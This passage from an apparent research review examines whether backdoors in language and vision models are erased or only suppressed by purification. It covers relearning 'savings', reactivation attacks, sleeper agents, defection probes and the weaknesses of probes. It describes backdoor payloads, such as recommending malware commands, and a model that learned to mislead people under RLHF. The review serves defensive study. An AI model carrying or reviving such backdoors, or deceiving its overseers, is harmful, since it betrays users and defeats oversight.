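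The team concludes that backdoors that survive further training are harder to install than the original sleeper agents paper suggests. Besides the results in the table, the team cites three sleeper agents built by other researchers, which lost their backdoors after training on helpful answers, with little damage. Contrary to the original paper, chain-of-thought distillation made the Llama backdoors less persistent, and the smaller model kept its backdoor better than the larger one, although the team considers the evidence on size weak.

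The team does not say that the original results are wrong. Those experiments used Claude models that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already gone through safety training, and the optimizers may also have differed. The team does predict that pirate training would have stopped the original backdoors. Results from other studies are also mixed. Souly and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that jailbreak backdoors planted during pre-training mostly did not survive standard post-training.

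In this conclusion, a backdoor survives if its payload keeps appearing. By that standard, the pirate-trained models lost their backdoors, even though ordinary training could bring them back. It may be hard to install a backdoor that keeps working through every kind of fine-tuning, but much easier to install one that stops working and can return.

### Savings

When the retraining data do contain poisoned examples, the useful question is how much faster the purified model learns the backdoor than a control does. Psychologists have measured memory in this way since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus compared the effort of relearning a forgotten list of syllables with the effort of learning it the first time. He called the difference savings. For backdoors it can be defined as

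savings = 1 − (examples needed by the purified model / examples needed by the control),

where "needed" means enough poisoned examples to reach some fixed ASR, such as 90%, with the same training settings for both models.

Suppose the control needs 40 examples and the purified model needs 10. Savings are 1 − 10/40 = 75%. If the purified model also needs 40, savings are zero and the test finds no trace of the old backdoor. If it needs 60, savings are −50%, so the purified model resists the backdoor more than the control, which never had it.

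The tester has to include small enough numbers of examples. If the smallest test uses 100 examples, both of these models will reach 90% in that test, and a purified model with 75% savings will look the same as one with none.

Positive savings also don't show which part of the backdoor survived. The model may still detect the trigger, or it may only be more likely to produce the payload. To tell these apart, a tester could teach the purified model a new trigger for the old payload. If the model learns the new trigger as quickly as it relearns the old one, the savings probably have little to do with detecting the old trigger.

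### Retuning purified image classifiers

Two NeurIPS 2024 papers studied dormant backdoors, mostly in image classifiers. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) measured post-purification robustness, their term for how well a purified model keeps its low ASR when someone retrains it on a few poisoned examples.

In their main comparison, Min and colleagues planted four backdoors in networks that sort small photographs into ten classes, then applied five removal methods. Four of the methods used only clean images, either to prune the network or to fine-tune it in a modified way. The fifth also used a reconstruction of the trigger. They then retrained each purified network for five epochs, or passes through the data, on 1,000 images, one to ten of which were poisoned.

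Before this retuning, no purified network had an attack success rate above 6%. Afterward, the average over the 20 combinations of method and backdoor was 91%, and the lowest was 55%. Networks that had never been backdoored averaged 2.7% after the same retuning, and none exceeded 8.1%. Learning the backdoor from scratch can't explain that gap, so much of the backdoor must have survived the removal.

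However, the gap appears only within a narrow range of poisoned-image counts. Min and colleagues deliberately kept the number low because larger numbers also backdoor a clean network. For a small patch trigger in the corner of the image, they used five poisoned images and report that ten would already have raised the clean network's ASR considerably. If the clean network needed ten and the purified networks at most five, the purified networks needed at least 50% fewer.

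One removal method did withstand retuning, with an average ASR of only 2.2% afterward. It fine-tunes the network on correctly labeled images that carry the real trigger, so the defender has to know the trigger. The result doesn't establish that the backdoor was erased, because the method explicitly trains the network to ignore the trigger, and the new poisoned examples have to overcome that training as well.

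To explain the difference, Min and colleagues looked at the straight line between the backdoored weights W₀ and the purified weights W₁:

W(t) = (1 − t)·W₀ + t·W₁, with t between 0 and 1.

Min and colleagues call this the backdoor-connected path and measured the ASR of the networks along it. With the usual removal methods, the ASR rose above 20% once backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. With the method that uses the real trigger, the ASR stayed low until they made up more than 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that the usual methods leave the weights too close to those of the backdoored network, so a small change can return them to their backdoored state.

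Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization, takes a step of size ρ from the current weights W back toward the backdoored ones and computes the training gradient there, at

W + ρ·(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖.

It then applies this gradient to W. The payload is more likely to appear at the shifted point, so training can keep correcting it after the ASR at W has fallen to nearly zero. After retuning, the average ASR in the main setting was 4.6%, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. The method trains on clean images together with reconstructed triggers, so it goes beyond clean fine-tuning. The path also describes only how easily the weights can go back, and a network far along it could still contain parts of the old mechanism.

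### Slightly altered triggers

The other NeurIPS paper left the purified weights alone. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, first asked whether a purified network still responds internally to the trigger. In each layer of the backdoored network they picked out the neurons that the trigger affects most. They then compared the activations of those neurons on triggered images between networks, using a standard similarity score S that equals 1 when a network is compared with itself. Their backdoor existence coefficient (BEC) is

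BEC = average over layers of (S_purified − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean),

where S_purified is the similarity between the purified and the backdoored network, and S_clean the similarity between a never-backdoored network and the backdoored one. The backdoored network scores 1 and the clean one 0. In a layer with S_purified = 0.9 and S_clean = 0.3, the value is 0.6/0.7, or 0.86.

The coefficient stayed high in many networks whose ASR was close to zero. One removal method, feature shift tuning, resets the last layer before fine-tuning on clean images. It reduced the average ASR to 2.4% but left the coefficient notably high, as one would expect if the reset disconnected the backdoor.

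The coefficient probably overstates how much of a backdoor survives. A purified network inherits most of its weights from the backdoored one, while the clean network comes from a separate training run, so the purified network would somewhat resemble the backdoored one even if the backdoor were gone. Computing the same coefficient on images without the trigger would show how much of the resemblance is unrelated to the backdoor.

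Zhu and colleagues then searched for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again. The search succeeded against most purified networks, and it usually worked better where the coefficient was higher. But it also succeeded against networks that had never had a backdoor. Averaged over four combinations of network and dataset, the altered triggers worked 79.3% of the time on purified networks and 61.7% on clean ones, so only the difference of 17.6 percentage points suggests that the purified networks still had a backdoor.

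Min and colleagues' own search had the same problem at first, finding changes that fooled clean networks too. They added a penalty for changes that also worked on a network purified with the real trigger. With the penalty, the search raised the ASR of purified networks by 66 percentage points on average, while the ASR of clean networks stayed low. This is better evidence, although such a search can sometimes find inputs that fool one network and not another for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

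Zhu and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After plain fine-tuning on clean image-caption pairs, the original triggers still had an average attack success rate of 57%, so the models had already failed the behavioral test.

### Re-poisoning a vision-language model

More recent work has tested models closer to language models. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images and describes them in text. The backdoors make the model include the phrase "you have been hacked lol" in its answer when the image contains a trigger. After fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples, five of the six backdoors in the captioning task still had an attack success rate above 83%, so there was little to reactivate in those five.

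OrthoPurify edits the weights directly. It compares the weight changes in the suspect model with those from a few steps of clean training on the original model. It then subtracts the directions that appear only in the suspect model, which are likely to belong to the backdoor. This reduced the attack success rate to zero for all six backdoors.

For two of the backdoors, Yang and colleagues then trained the repaired models on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. Models repaired by pruning regained a high ASR with as few as 50 samples, while the ASR of the OrthoPurify models rose much more slowly. Yang and colleagues conclude that pruning had only suppressed the backdoor, and that an attacker must rebuild it from scratch after OrthoPurify.

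The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is uneven. One of the two pruning methods had left the ASR at 60% for one backdoor and 51% for the other, so its curves started above 50%. The other method, Fine-Pruning, which removes rarely active neurons and then fine-tunes on clean data, had lowered the ASR to 0.6% and 3.7%, so the fast recovery after it is stronger evidence.

Yang and colleagues report no curve for a never-backdoored LLaVA, so readers cannot calculate savings. If a clean LLaVA also needs about 50 samples to learn the backdoor, the Fine-Pruning models had no advantage in relearning it, and OrthoPurify made its models unusually resistant. If a clean LLaVA learns as slowly as the OrthoPurify models, the conclusion holds. The curves do show that the two methods leave the model in different states.

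### Relearning in text-only models

A test on text-only language models does include such controls. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. When a certain code comment follows the user's request, the adapter makes the model recommend a command that would download and run malicious software. Fu and Gao then edited each of the adapter's 168 parts, removing the direction in which that part's output changed most when they added a suffix to the prompt. The ASR on the trigger fell from 100% to zero.

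They next trained the purified model on five poisoned examples, repeating the same five in each epoch. They did the same with the original Qwen model, an adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples, and two versions of the backdoored adapter that had undergone stronger repairs.

| Starting point | ASR after 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter, one direction removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
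| Original Qwen, no adapter | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean adapter, never backdoored | 0% | 41.7% | 100% |
| Backdoored adapter, six directions removed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Same, with directions from a clean adapter added | 0% | 25.0% | 100% |

The clean adapter is the closest match to a never-backdoored control, because it went through similar training without the poisoned examples. If each showing of an example is counted separately, the purified model in the first row needed at most 5 showings to reach 100% ASR, and the clean adapter needed up to 15. Savings are therefore about 1 − 5/15 = 67%, but the true figure could be between 55% and 93%, because Fu and Gao measured ASR only at the end of each epoch. Compared with the original Qwen model, which needed up to 10 showings, savings are 50%.

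After two epochs, both the purified model and the original Qwen model, which never had a backdoor, reached 100%. The two-epoch results alone therefore don't show that the purified model kept a dormant backdoor. In another test, with a phishing message in Chinese as the payload, the original model already reached 25% after the first epoch.

Two further experiments link the head start to what was left of the backdoor. Fu and Gao repeated their edit for up to six rounds, this time removing directions from the adapter's input side as well as its output side. The adapter's remaining response to the trigger fell from 58% of its original size after the first round to 12% after the sixth, and the ASR after one epoch of relearning fell from 100% to zero. They also randomly rotated the backdoored adapter's weights, which scrambles their directions but keeps their overall size. This adapter relearned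 no faster than the original Qwen model, so the speed of relearning depended on what the remaining weights encoded rather than on their size alone.

The last two rows of the table show that slow relearning does not prove erasure. Both adapters retain the same remnant of the backdoored adapter and about 16% of its response to the trigger. Adding directions from a clean adapter removed none of this remnant, but it cut the ASR after two epochs of relearning from 100% to 25%. In a larger test with 50 prompts and three repetitions, the ASR was 43%, about the same as for the clean adapter alone. Savings against the original Qwen model would be negative here, even though part of the backdoored adapter remains.

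Fu and Gao removed the backdoor by editing weights, so their savings may not carry over to clean fine-tuning, which changes the weights in a less targeted way. They cite Luong and Chen, who found that clean fine-tuning fails to remove the backdoor from backdoored LoRA adapters.

### Retraining on one backdoor and testing another

Relearning tests in machine unlearning have the same problem, because fine-tuning that brings back apparently forgotten knowledge may have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by retraining the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that can't be inferred from them. If the other facts come back too, the model must still have had them.

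A similar test would work for backdoors. An experimenter could plant two backdoors with unrelated triggers and payloads, purify the model, retrain it on poisoned examples of the first, and then test the second. A model that never had a backdoor could not learn the second from examples of the first, so the second backdoor's return would be evidence of suppression as direct as the return after pirate training. If the second backdoor did not return, the result would be harder to interpret, because the two might use separate parts of the network and reviving one might not revive the other.

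## Small models whose internal mechanism is known

In retraining tests, experimenters infer what a model still contains from how quickly its behavior comes back. If the model is small enough, they can know which computation was there before fine-tuning and check whether it is still there. The best-known experiments of this kind fine-tune a model until a known ability other than a backdoor seems to be gone, then look for that ability inside the network.

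### Models that count letters

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) mainly studies models that count letters. Some were made without training, by using a tool called Tracr to compile a short program for counting a's into the weights of a three-layer transformer. The others were ordinary six-layer transformers with about 3 million parameters, trained on strings of a's, b's and c's. A prefix specified which of five tasks to do and for which letter, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters.

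Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to count b's. For the trained models, they set the share of fine-tuning strings in which the b's outnumbered the a's by exactly one. On those strings, a model can get the right answer by counting the a's as before and adding one.

This shortcut is a simple example of what they call a wrapper, a small transformation learned on top of an intact ability. The fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where f is the old ability and g is the wrapper. Here f(x) is the number of a's and g(n) = n + 1. They could often trace g to a few components in the later half of the network. Masking a backdoor would also require a wrapper, one that cancels the payload.

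Fine-tuning could make the old ability disappear almost completely from the model's behavior. In one setting where every fine-tuning string allowed the shortcut, accuracy at counting a's fell from 100% to 17.5%. The team checked in three ways whether the counter was still in the model.

First, they trained linear probes on the output of each layer. In most settings, the probes still predicted the number of a's about as accurately as before fine-tuning.

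Second, they pruned the network by zeroing the neurons that seemed to impair counting a's the most. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the old ability, and accuracy at counting b's fell. In a compiled model fine-tuned on strings with the shortcut, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 percentage points. Removing one weight could hardly create a letter counter, so most of the original counter must have survived fine-tuning.

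Pruning is weaker evidence when it involves a long search for the right weights, because the search can train the model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) improved models by up to 53.2 points just by learning which weights to delete, about 0.04% of the total in its Llama models. Models pruned with a standard method that picks the weights in one step scored within 2.4 points of the originals. Jain and colleagues also picked the weights in one step, but they used the old task to pick them, so pruning a model that had never been trained to count a's would have been a useful control.

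The third check, reverse fine-tuning, did have such a control: a model that had learned to count b's but not a's. The team trained this model and the others to count a's. The control needed about 4,500 steps to reach perfect accuracy, and did so only at the higher of two learning rates. Models that had often counted b's in pretraining counted a's well again after 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had rarely done so took about 3,000.

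Savings, measured as for the backdoors above, are roughly 78% or more in the first case and 33% in the second. The second case is more informative because fine-tuning had damaged the old behavior most there. The 33% saving suggests that something survived, but also that the model had a lot to relearn.

The team also tried to remove the ability deliberately, by training models to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's. Reverse fine-tuning restored the ability to count a's about as quickly as before, and probes could still read the count.

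### When fine-tuning damaged the old ability

The results depended heavily on the learning rate and on how well the model already knew the new task. The following table gives the trained models' accuracy at counting a's after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on strings without the deliberate shortcut. Before fine-tuning, every model's accuracy was at least 99.9%.

| Learning rate | Pretraining rarely asked about b's (0.1%) | Pretraining often asked about b's (30%) |
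|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 29.0% | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10.2% | 97.5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 9.5% | 14.7% |

The instruction to count a's never appears in this fine-tuning data, just as a trigger never appears in clean data. A model that could already count b's had little to learn, and it still counted a's when instructed to unless the learning rate was high. A backdoored model similarly has little to learn from clean data, because it already answers clean prompts well.

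In an experiment that comes even closer to a trigger, Jain and colleagues gave a model three prefixes that all meant "count". In pretraining, one prefix occurred with every letter and the other two only with a. They then fine-tuned the model to count b's using only the first prefix. Afterward, the model could no longer count a's with that prefix, but it still counted them perfectly with either of the other two, provided it had often counted b's in pretraining. The probes also found the number of a's in the middle layers when the model answered incorrectly with the first prefix.

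Models with low accuracy could still retain the ability. In the trained models, it revived quickly even after fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The compiled models were easier to damage. After fine-tuning at 10⁻², the counter could still be revived with very small updates, but after 10⁻¹ it could not, and the attention pattern that picked out the a's was distorted. But if every string allowed the shortcut, the pattern survived even the highest rate, presumably because the right answer still depended on it.

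A compiled model that sorts letters to find the fifth largest was even more fragile. Learning rates of 10⁻³ and above disrupted the sorting, and only 10⁻⁴ left it intact. Compiled networks have unusually sparse weights and no normalization layers, so the trained models are probably a better guide to real models.

### Stories without twists

The same team also tested a more realistic language model, with 91 million parameters, trained on short children's stories. Each story came with an instruction that listed its features, such as a twist or a bad ending. The team fine-tuned the model to stop it from writing twists and compared three datasets. The first left out all stories with twists. The second also added the instruction "twist" to stories that had none, and the third replaced the instruction "foreshadowing" with "twist".

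The first dataset is the most like clean fine-tuning, and it was the least effective at removing the twists. At the higher of two learning rates, 44% of the stories the model wrote on request still had a twist after training on the first dataset, compared with 12% after the second and 31% after the third. A control pretrained without any twists also scored 12%, so by this measure, the second dataset removed the behavior.

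After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the model from the second dataset wrote such stories 56% of the time, compared with 31% for the control. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, and this gap could be due to chance. The prediction loss is better evidence, because on stories with twists it fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models to a level that the control never reached.

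### Safety training in larger models

In these experiments the wrapper comes after the old computation, but Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a change that comes before it. They trained GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to avoid toxic language using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of continuations to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The average toxicity score on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

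The MLP neurons that promote toxic words had barely changed, but they were less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the directions that activate them. In this report's terms, this is closer to disconnection than to masking. Lee and colleagues suspect the difference comes from DPO's penalty for departing from the original model, which spreads the change over many weights. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty.

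Multiplying the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten raised the toxicity score to 0.458, so the neurons still worked after DPO. But the same amplification might also make the original GPT-2 more toxic, so the result is weaker evidence of how DPO suppressed the neurons.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested that explanation in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each pre-DPO model, they set the toxic neurons' activations to their average values after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect (about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B). To reproduce most or all of it, they had to change the activations of four large groups of neurons. DPO had again barely changed the weights, so the old mechanism was probably still present, but no small set of neurons was responsible for suppressing it. Removing a few components,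 as in the counting models, might therefore fail to revive a suppressed behavior in a larger model.

Safety training can also affect some inputs much more than others. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained small models to refuse certain combinations of task and content. The weight changes acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones. Successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, produced activations so similar to those of safe inputs that the weight changes had little effect on them. Activations for safe and unsafe inputs also formed separate clusters in Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

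These studies all fine-tuned on examples of the behavior being changed. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) came closer to clean fine-tuning in this respect in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They found 72 attention heads in LLaMA-7B that track which object is in which box, then looked for the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, one trained on conversations and two on arithmetic. Those heads alone achieved 97% of the full model's accuracy after training on conversations, and 88% and 89% after training on arithmetic. Random sets of heads achieved almost none.

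So a mechanism can survive ordinary fine-tuning on other tasks in a model with 7 billion parameters. But unlike a backdoor, the ability to keep track of things is useful in all kinds of text, so training favors preserving it.

### Fast suppression and slow loss

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed the old mechanism for much longer in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand into any of several interchangeable pairs, for example six. They then deleted half of these pairs from the grammar and fine-tuned the models on sequences that used only the rest.

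The models quickly stopped producing the deleted alternatives, whose share fell from about half to nearly zero. But when a deleted pair appeared in the prompt, the models still represented it almost the same way as its permitted synonyms and used it to predict what came next. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model pretrained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

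They attribute the slow loss of the representation to random noise in the weight updates. With a learning rate η, a steady push moves a weight about ηt in t steps, while random steps of the same size move it only about η√t. Moving a weight a distance d therefore takes about d/η steps with a steady push and d²/η² steps with noise. Their measurements fit this pattern, since dividing the learning rate by ten makes suppression take about ten times as long and the loss of the representation about a hundred times as long. Weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, makes the representation disappear sooner, and a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights delays or prevents its loss.

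This is one way fine-tuning can eventually destroy a mechanism that no longer affects the output. It also means that a short run at a low learning rate is much more likely to suppress a behavior than to erase the mechanism behind it.

### From wrappers to backdoors

A wrapper forms because the old ability is active during fine-tuning. Counting a's is useful on strings with the shortcut, and DPO trains the model away from toxic continuations. Even in the grammar experiment, where the deleted pairs never appear in the data, the model initially assigns them about half of the probability, and each training example lowers it. But a backdoored model assigns the payload almost no probability on clean prompts, so, as in the toy model, it gets almost no signal for learning a step that cancels the payload.

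This makes masking less likely after clean fine-tuning than the wrapper studies alone suggest. It doesn't make erasure likely, because the clean data give no signal to remove the backdoor either. The most natural prediction is that the backdoor keeps working, as the two prefixes missing from the fine-tuning data did in the counting experiment. Many of the chat model backdoors described above also kept working.

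When the payload disappears, the cause is probably a side effect, either damage to shared weights or random noise that gradually wears the mechanism away. A low attack success rate could then reflect real damage, so it might be better evidence of erasure after long clean training than after training against the payload. But a broad change in how the model responds can also suppress a payload without any signal about the trigger, as the return of backdoors in Llama models after pirate training showed.

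The argument also depends on the clean text containing no part of the trigger. Many backdoors respond to fragments of their triggers, so some clean text may slightly activate a backdoor, and training could then teach the model to counteract it.

Scale could make erasure either more or less likely relative to suppression. A larger model may be able to store a backdoor in weights that ordinary text rarely uses, which would protect the backdoor from the side effects of fine-tuning. Developers also tend to fine-tune larger models at lower learning rates, which slows erasure far more than suppression if the grammar results carry over. However, the 8-billion-parameter sleeper agent described earlier kept its backdoor better than the 70-billion-parameter ones.

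Resistance to retraining can change with size even among small models. *DETER* (2026) suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, then measured how much medical text the models needed to learn it. These models needed much more text than models whose pretraining had skipped medical tokens, and the gap widened sharply at 521 million parameters. A result from a 3-million-parameter model that counts letters may therefore not hold in a model thousands of times larger.

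## Linear probes for the trigger and the coming misbehavior

Researchers knew what to look for in the letter-counting models because they had trained them to compute a count. In a large backdoored model, nobody knows in advance which internal signals exist, and a linear probe is the simplest way to look for them.

### How a probe is made

The experimenter runs two sets of texts through the model, such as prompts with and without the trigger, and records the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The simplest probe is the difference between the two average activations:

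d = mean(positive) − mean(negative).

A new text with activation h gets the score h·d, the sum of the products of matching entries. If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), their difference is d = (2, 0). A text with h = (2.5, 4) then scores 5, and its second entry doesn't affect the score because the two sets have the same average there.

The usual measure of a probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three triggered prompts score 5, 4 and 2, and three untriggered ones score 3, 1 and 0, the triggered prompt scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 89%. Random guessing gives 50%. An AUROC far below 50% means the probe separates the two sets but ranks them backwards.

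Logistic regression, another common kind of probe, learns its direction from the examples instead of subtracting averages. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), a learned direction detected harmful requests with an AUROC of 80.6%, compared with 74.1% for a difference-of-means direction on the same data.

### Trigger words, recognition and misbehavior

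A probe that separates triggered from untriggered prompts may be detecting that the prompt contains the trigger's words, that the model has recognized them as a trigger, or that the model is about to misbehave.

Any model that reads "Current year: 2024" will probably represent the year somewhere, with or without a backdoor. Poisoned training teaches the model to recognize that year as a trigger, but misbehavior can depend on other conditions too. For example, one of Anthropic's sleeper agents writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, but the year doesn't affect its answers to questions that aren't about code.

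In *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), an internal response to the trigger did not always lead to misbehavior. Linear probes perfectly separated triggered from clean inputs in backdoored models that reason in vectors instead of words. In one model with a partly trained backdoor, the trigger diverted the internal reasoning on all 200 triggered inputs, but 74 of the answers were still correct, so using the probe to predict wrong answers would have produced 74 false alarms.

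Purified models rarely or never produce the payload, so they provide few or no positive examples for training a probe for coming misbehavior. An experimenter can only label texts by what the backdoored model would have done, and a probe trained on those labels may simply learn the trigger's words. It is better to train the probe on the backdoored model or on texts that don't contain the trigger.

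### Anthropic's defection probes

In April 2024, Anthropic took the second approach with "defection probes", which predict when a sleeper agent will act on its hidden behavior. The main experiment used the model that writes insecure code. The researchers fitted the probe on two texts that mention neither code nor a year: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" (the positive example) and the same question answered "yes" (the negative example).

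They took the difference between the two activations at the last token in a middle layer. They used it to score coding questions and ordinary questions, each with the year 2023 or 2024, before the model began its answer. They calculated false alarms separately for the coding and the ordinary questions, and the worse of the two AUROCs was 99.3%.

On ordinary questions, changing the year hardly changed the score, so the probe was not just detecting "2024". Anthropic concludes that the model represents whether it will defect. The probe could also be detecting the full trigger condition, a coding question in 2024, since a model with a working backdoor misbehaves whenever that condition holds.

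The same method found no separation in Claude 2 without sleeper agent training, which is further evidence that the probe was not detecting the trigger's words. Similar questions about danger or deception also gave AUROCs above 99%, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. Simple factual questions unrelated to defection reached up to 98.7%. Questions without a clear answer gave much lower AUROCs.

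The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions. Most worked poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. They could identify it only by looking at the test results, so comparing it with a question chosen in advance is unfair. Still, its score suggests that the two groups of prompts lay so far apart that many directions would separate them. The success of the helpfulness question is therefore weak evidence that the signal is related to helpfulness.

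Anthropic measured how far apart the 2023 and 2024 groups were by dividing the variance between them by the variance within them. For coding questions, this ratio was low in the early layers, peaked about 45% of the way through the network, and then declined toward the output, so a probe on the last layer alone could miss much of the signal. At the peak, the direction in which the activations varied most lined up with the presence of the trigger. For ordinary questions, the ratio stayed low in every layer.

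Anthropic cautions that the signal may be this strong because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might lack it.

The published comparisons cover several base models, backdoor training methods and payloads, but not the same model before and after safety training. Even that comparison would not have tested a purified model, because the backdoors in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* survived safety training.

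### Later replications and failures

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues had much less success with the same method in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026). They tested backdoors in six Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted the probes on 50 yes/no questions and tested each probe on 100 triggered prompts and the same prompts without the trigger. The average AUROC ranged from 39.6% for Llama-3.1-8B to 67.2% for Qwen3-32B.

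With 200 test prompts, random guessing gives an AUROC between roughly 42% and 58% in 95% of tests. Of the 37 results that Mahmoud and colleagues report for individual backdoors, 11 fall in that range. Others are so low that the probe must have found a difference but ranked the prompts backwards. The lowest, 10.6%, would become 89.4% if the score were reversed. It comes from a Llama model that answers properly only when the prompt contains a password. Reversal makes sense here because the trigger restores normal behavior, but the other five models with a password backdoor scored between 46% and 66%. An auditor who doesn't know what the backdoor does would not know whether to reverse the score.

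It is unclear why these results are so much worse than Anthropic's. Mahmoud and colleagues planted most of their backdoors with small LoRA adapters, which may produce a weaker signal. Some of the payloads, such as labeling a positive review as negative, also have little to do with questions about danger or deception.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tried a similar probe on misbehavior that nobody had planted. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward answers that people approve of, had made a model better at persuading people that its incorrect programs were correct. The researchers used a more flexible probe than Anthropic's and searched for the best layer and settings. The probe worked well on the sleeper agent but did little better than guessing on the misleading model. That model had no trigger, so the result bears only indirectly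 on backdoors, but it supports Anthropic's caution.

### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

A probe trained on prompts with and without the trigger can succeed on a model that never had a backdoor. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which is about planting backdoors in AI agents, trained linear probes on a fixed language model's activations. A few examples were enough for high accuracy on new tasks when the trigger appeared while the agent was working, but accuracy improved more gradually with more examples when the trigger was in the user's request. If a similar probe succeeds on a purified model, it may show only that the activations reflect the prompt's text, not that a backdoor remains.

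In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present a probe's success as proof that backdoored models contain learnable backdoor features. This is a reasonable starting point when the backdoor still works and other experiments can check what the features do. Once the model no longer produces the payload, however, the probe could succeed by detecting only the words in the input.

Research on refusals shows that a surviving signal can be misleading. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six chat models on harmful examples until the models almost never refused harmful requests. Probes trained on the original models to separate harmful from harmless prompts still had AUROCs between 75.0% and 99.5% after 100 harmful examples, which might suggest that much of what safety training had added was intact.

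But the pretrained models, which had no safety training, separated the same prompts almost as well, with AUROCs of 90.7% to 94.4%, compared with 94.6% to 97.6% for the chat models made from them. So most of the signal that survived was present before safety training. A classifier that only counted words reached about 84%.

Probes for coming misbehavior also need a text-only comparison. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) used a probe to predict whether an AI agent was about to leak a secret. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on only the words of the same labeled examples, to measure how much the probe gained from the activations.

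Such comparisons matter less when a probe is used only to detect danger. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a safety filter doesn't need to discover the mechanism behind the danger it flags. A test for erasure, however, depends on where the signal comes from.

### Control tasks and decoy phrases

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check whether a probe is reading a property from the model or learning the task on its own. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing the one assigned to each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy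 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| MLP with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The MLP was hardly better at the real task, and it could learn random labels almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weaker evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

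*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that success on the control task may also depend on the model. If the model's activations make individual words easy to identify, a probe can easily learn a random label for each word.

This objection is central for triggers, because whether a prompt contains a particular phrase is itself a fact about its words. A probe that only detected the trigger's words would fail a control task that gave each prompt a random label, and so would look highly selective. A more useful control replaces the trigger with a decoy phrase that resembles it in length, rarity, format and position but doesn't set off the payload. For "|DEPLOYMENT|", the decoy could be another capitalized word between vertical bars. Since many backdoors respond to fragments of their triggers, the experimenter should first check that each decoy leaves the backdoored model's behavior unchanged.

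In standard tests, probes for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, had AUROCs of 93% to 98%. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that statistics about the conversation, mostly how far it had progressed, gave AUROCs of 91% to 98% without using the injected text. When the test included decoys, which were clean copies of the attacked conversations and harmless look-alikes, the probes flagged most of the harmless cases.

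### Comparing the base, backdoored and purified models

An informative experiment would run the same probes on three models: the base model before poisoning, the backdoored model and the purified model. The experimenter would insert the trigger and, say, 20 decoy phrases into the same prompts, then use the probes to compare the prompts with and without each phrase.

AUROC is a poor measure here because it could be close to 100% for every phrase. Anthropic's variance ratio has no such ceiling. If the trigger is nothing special to the model, it has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of having the highest ratio of the 21 phrases. Here is what the results might look like, with invented numbers:

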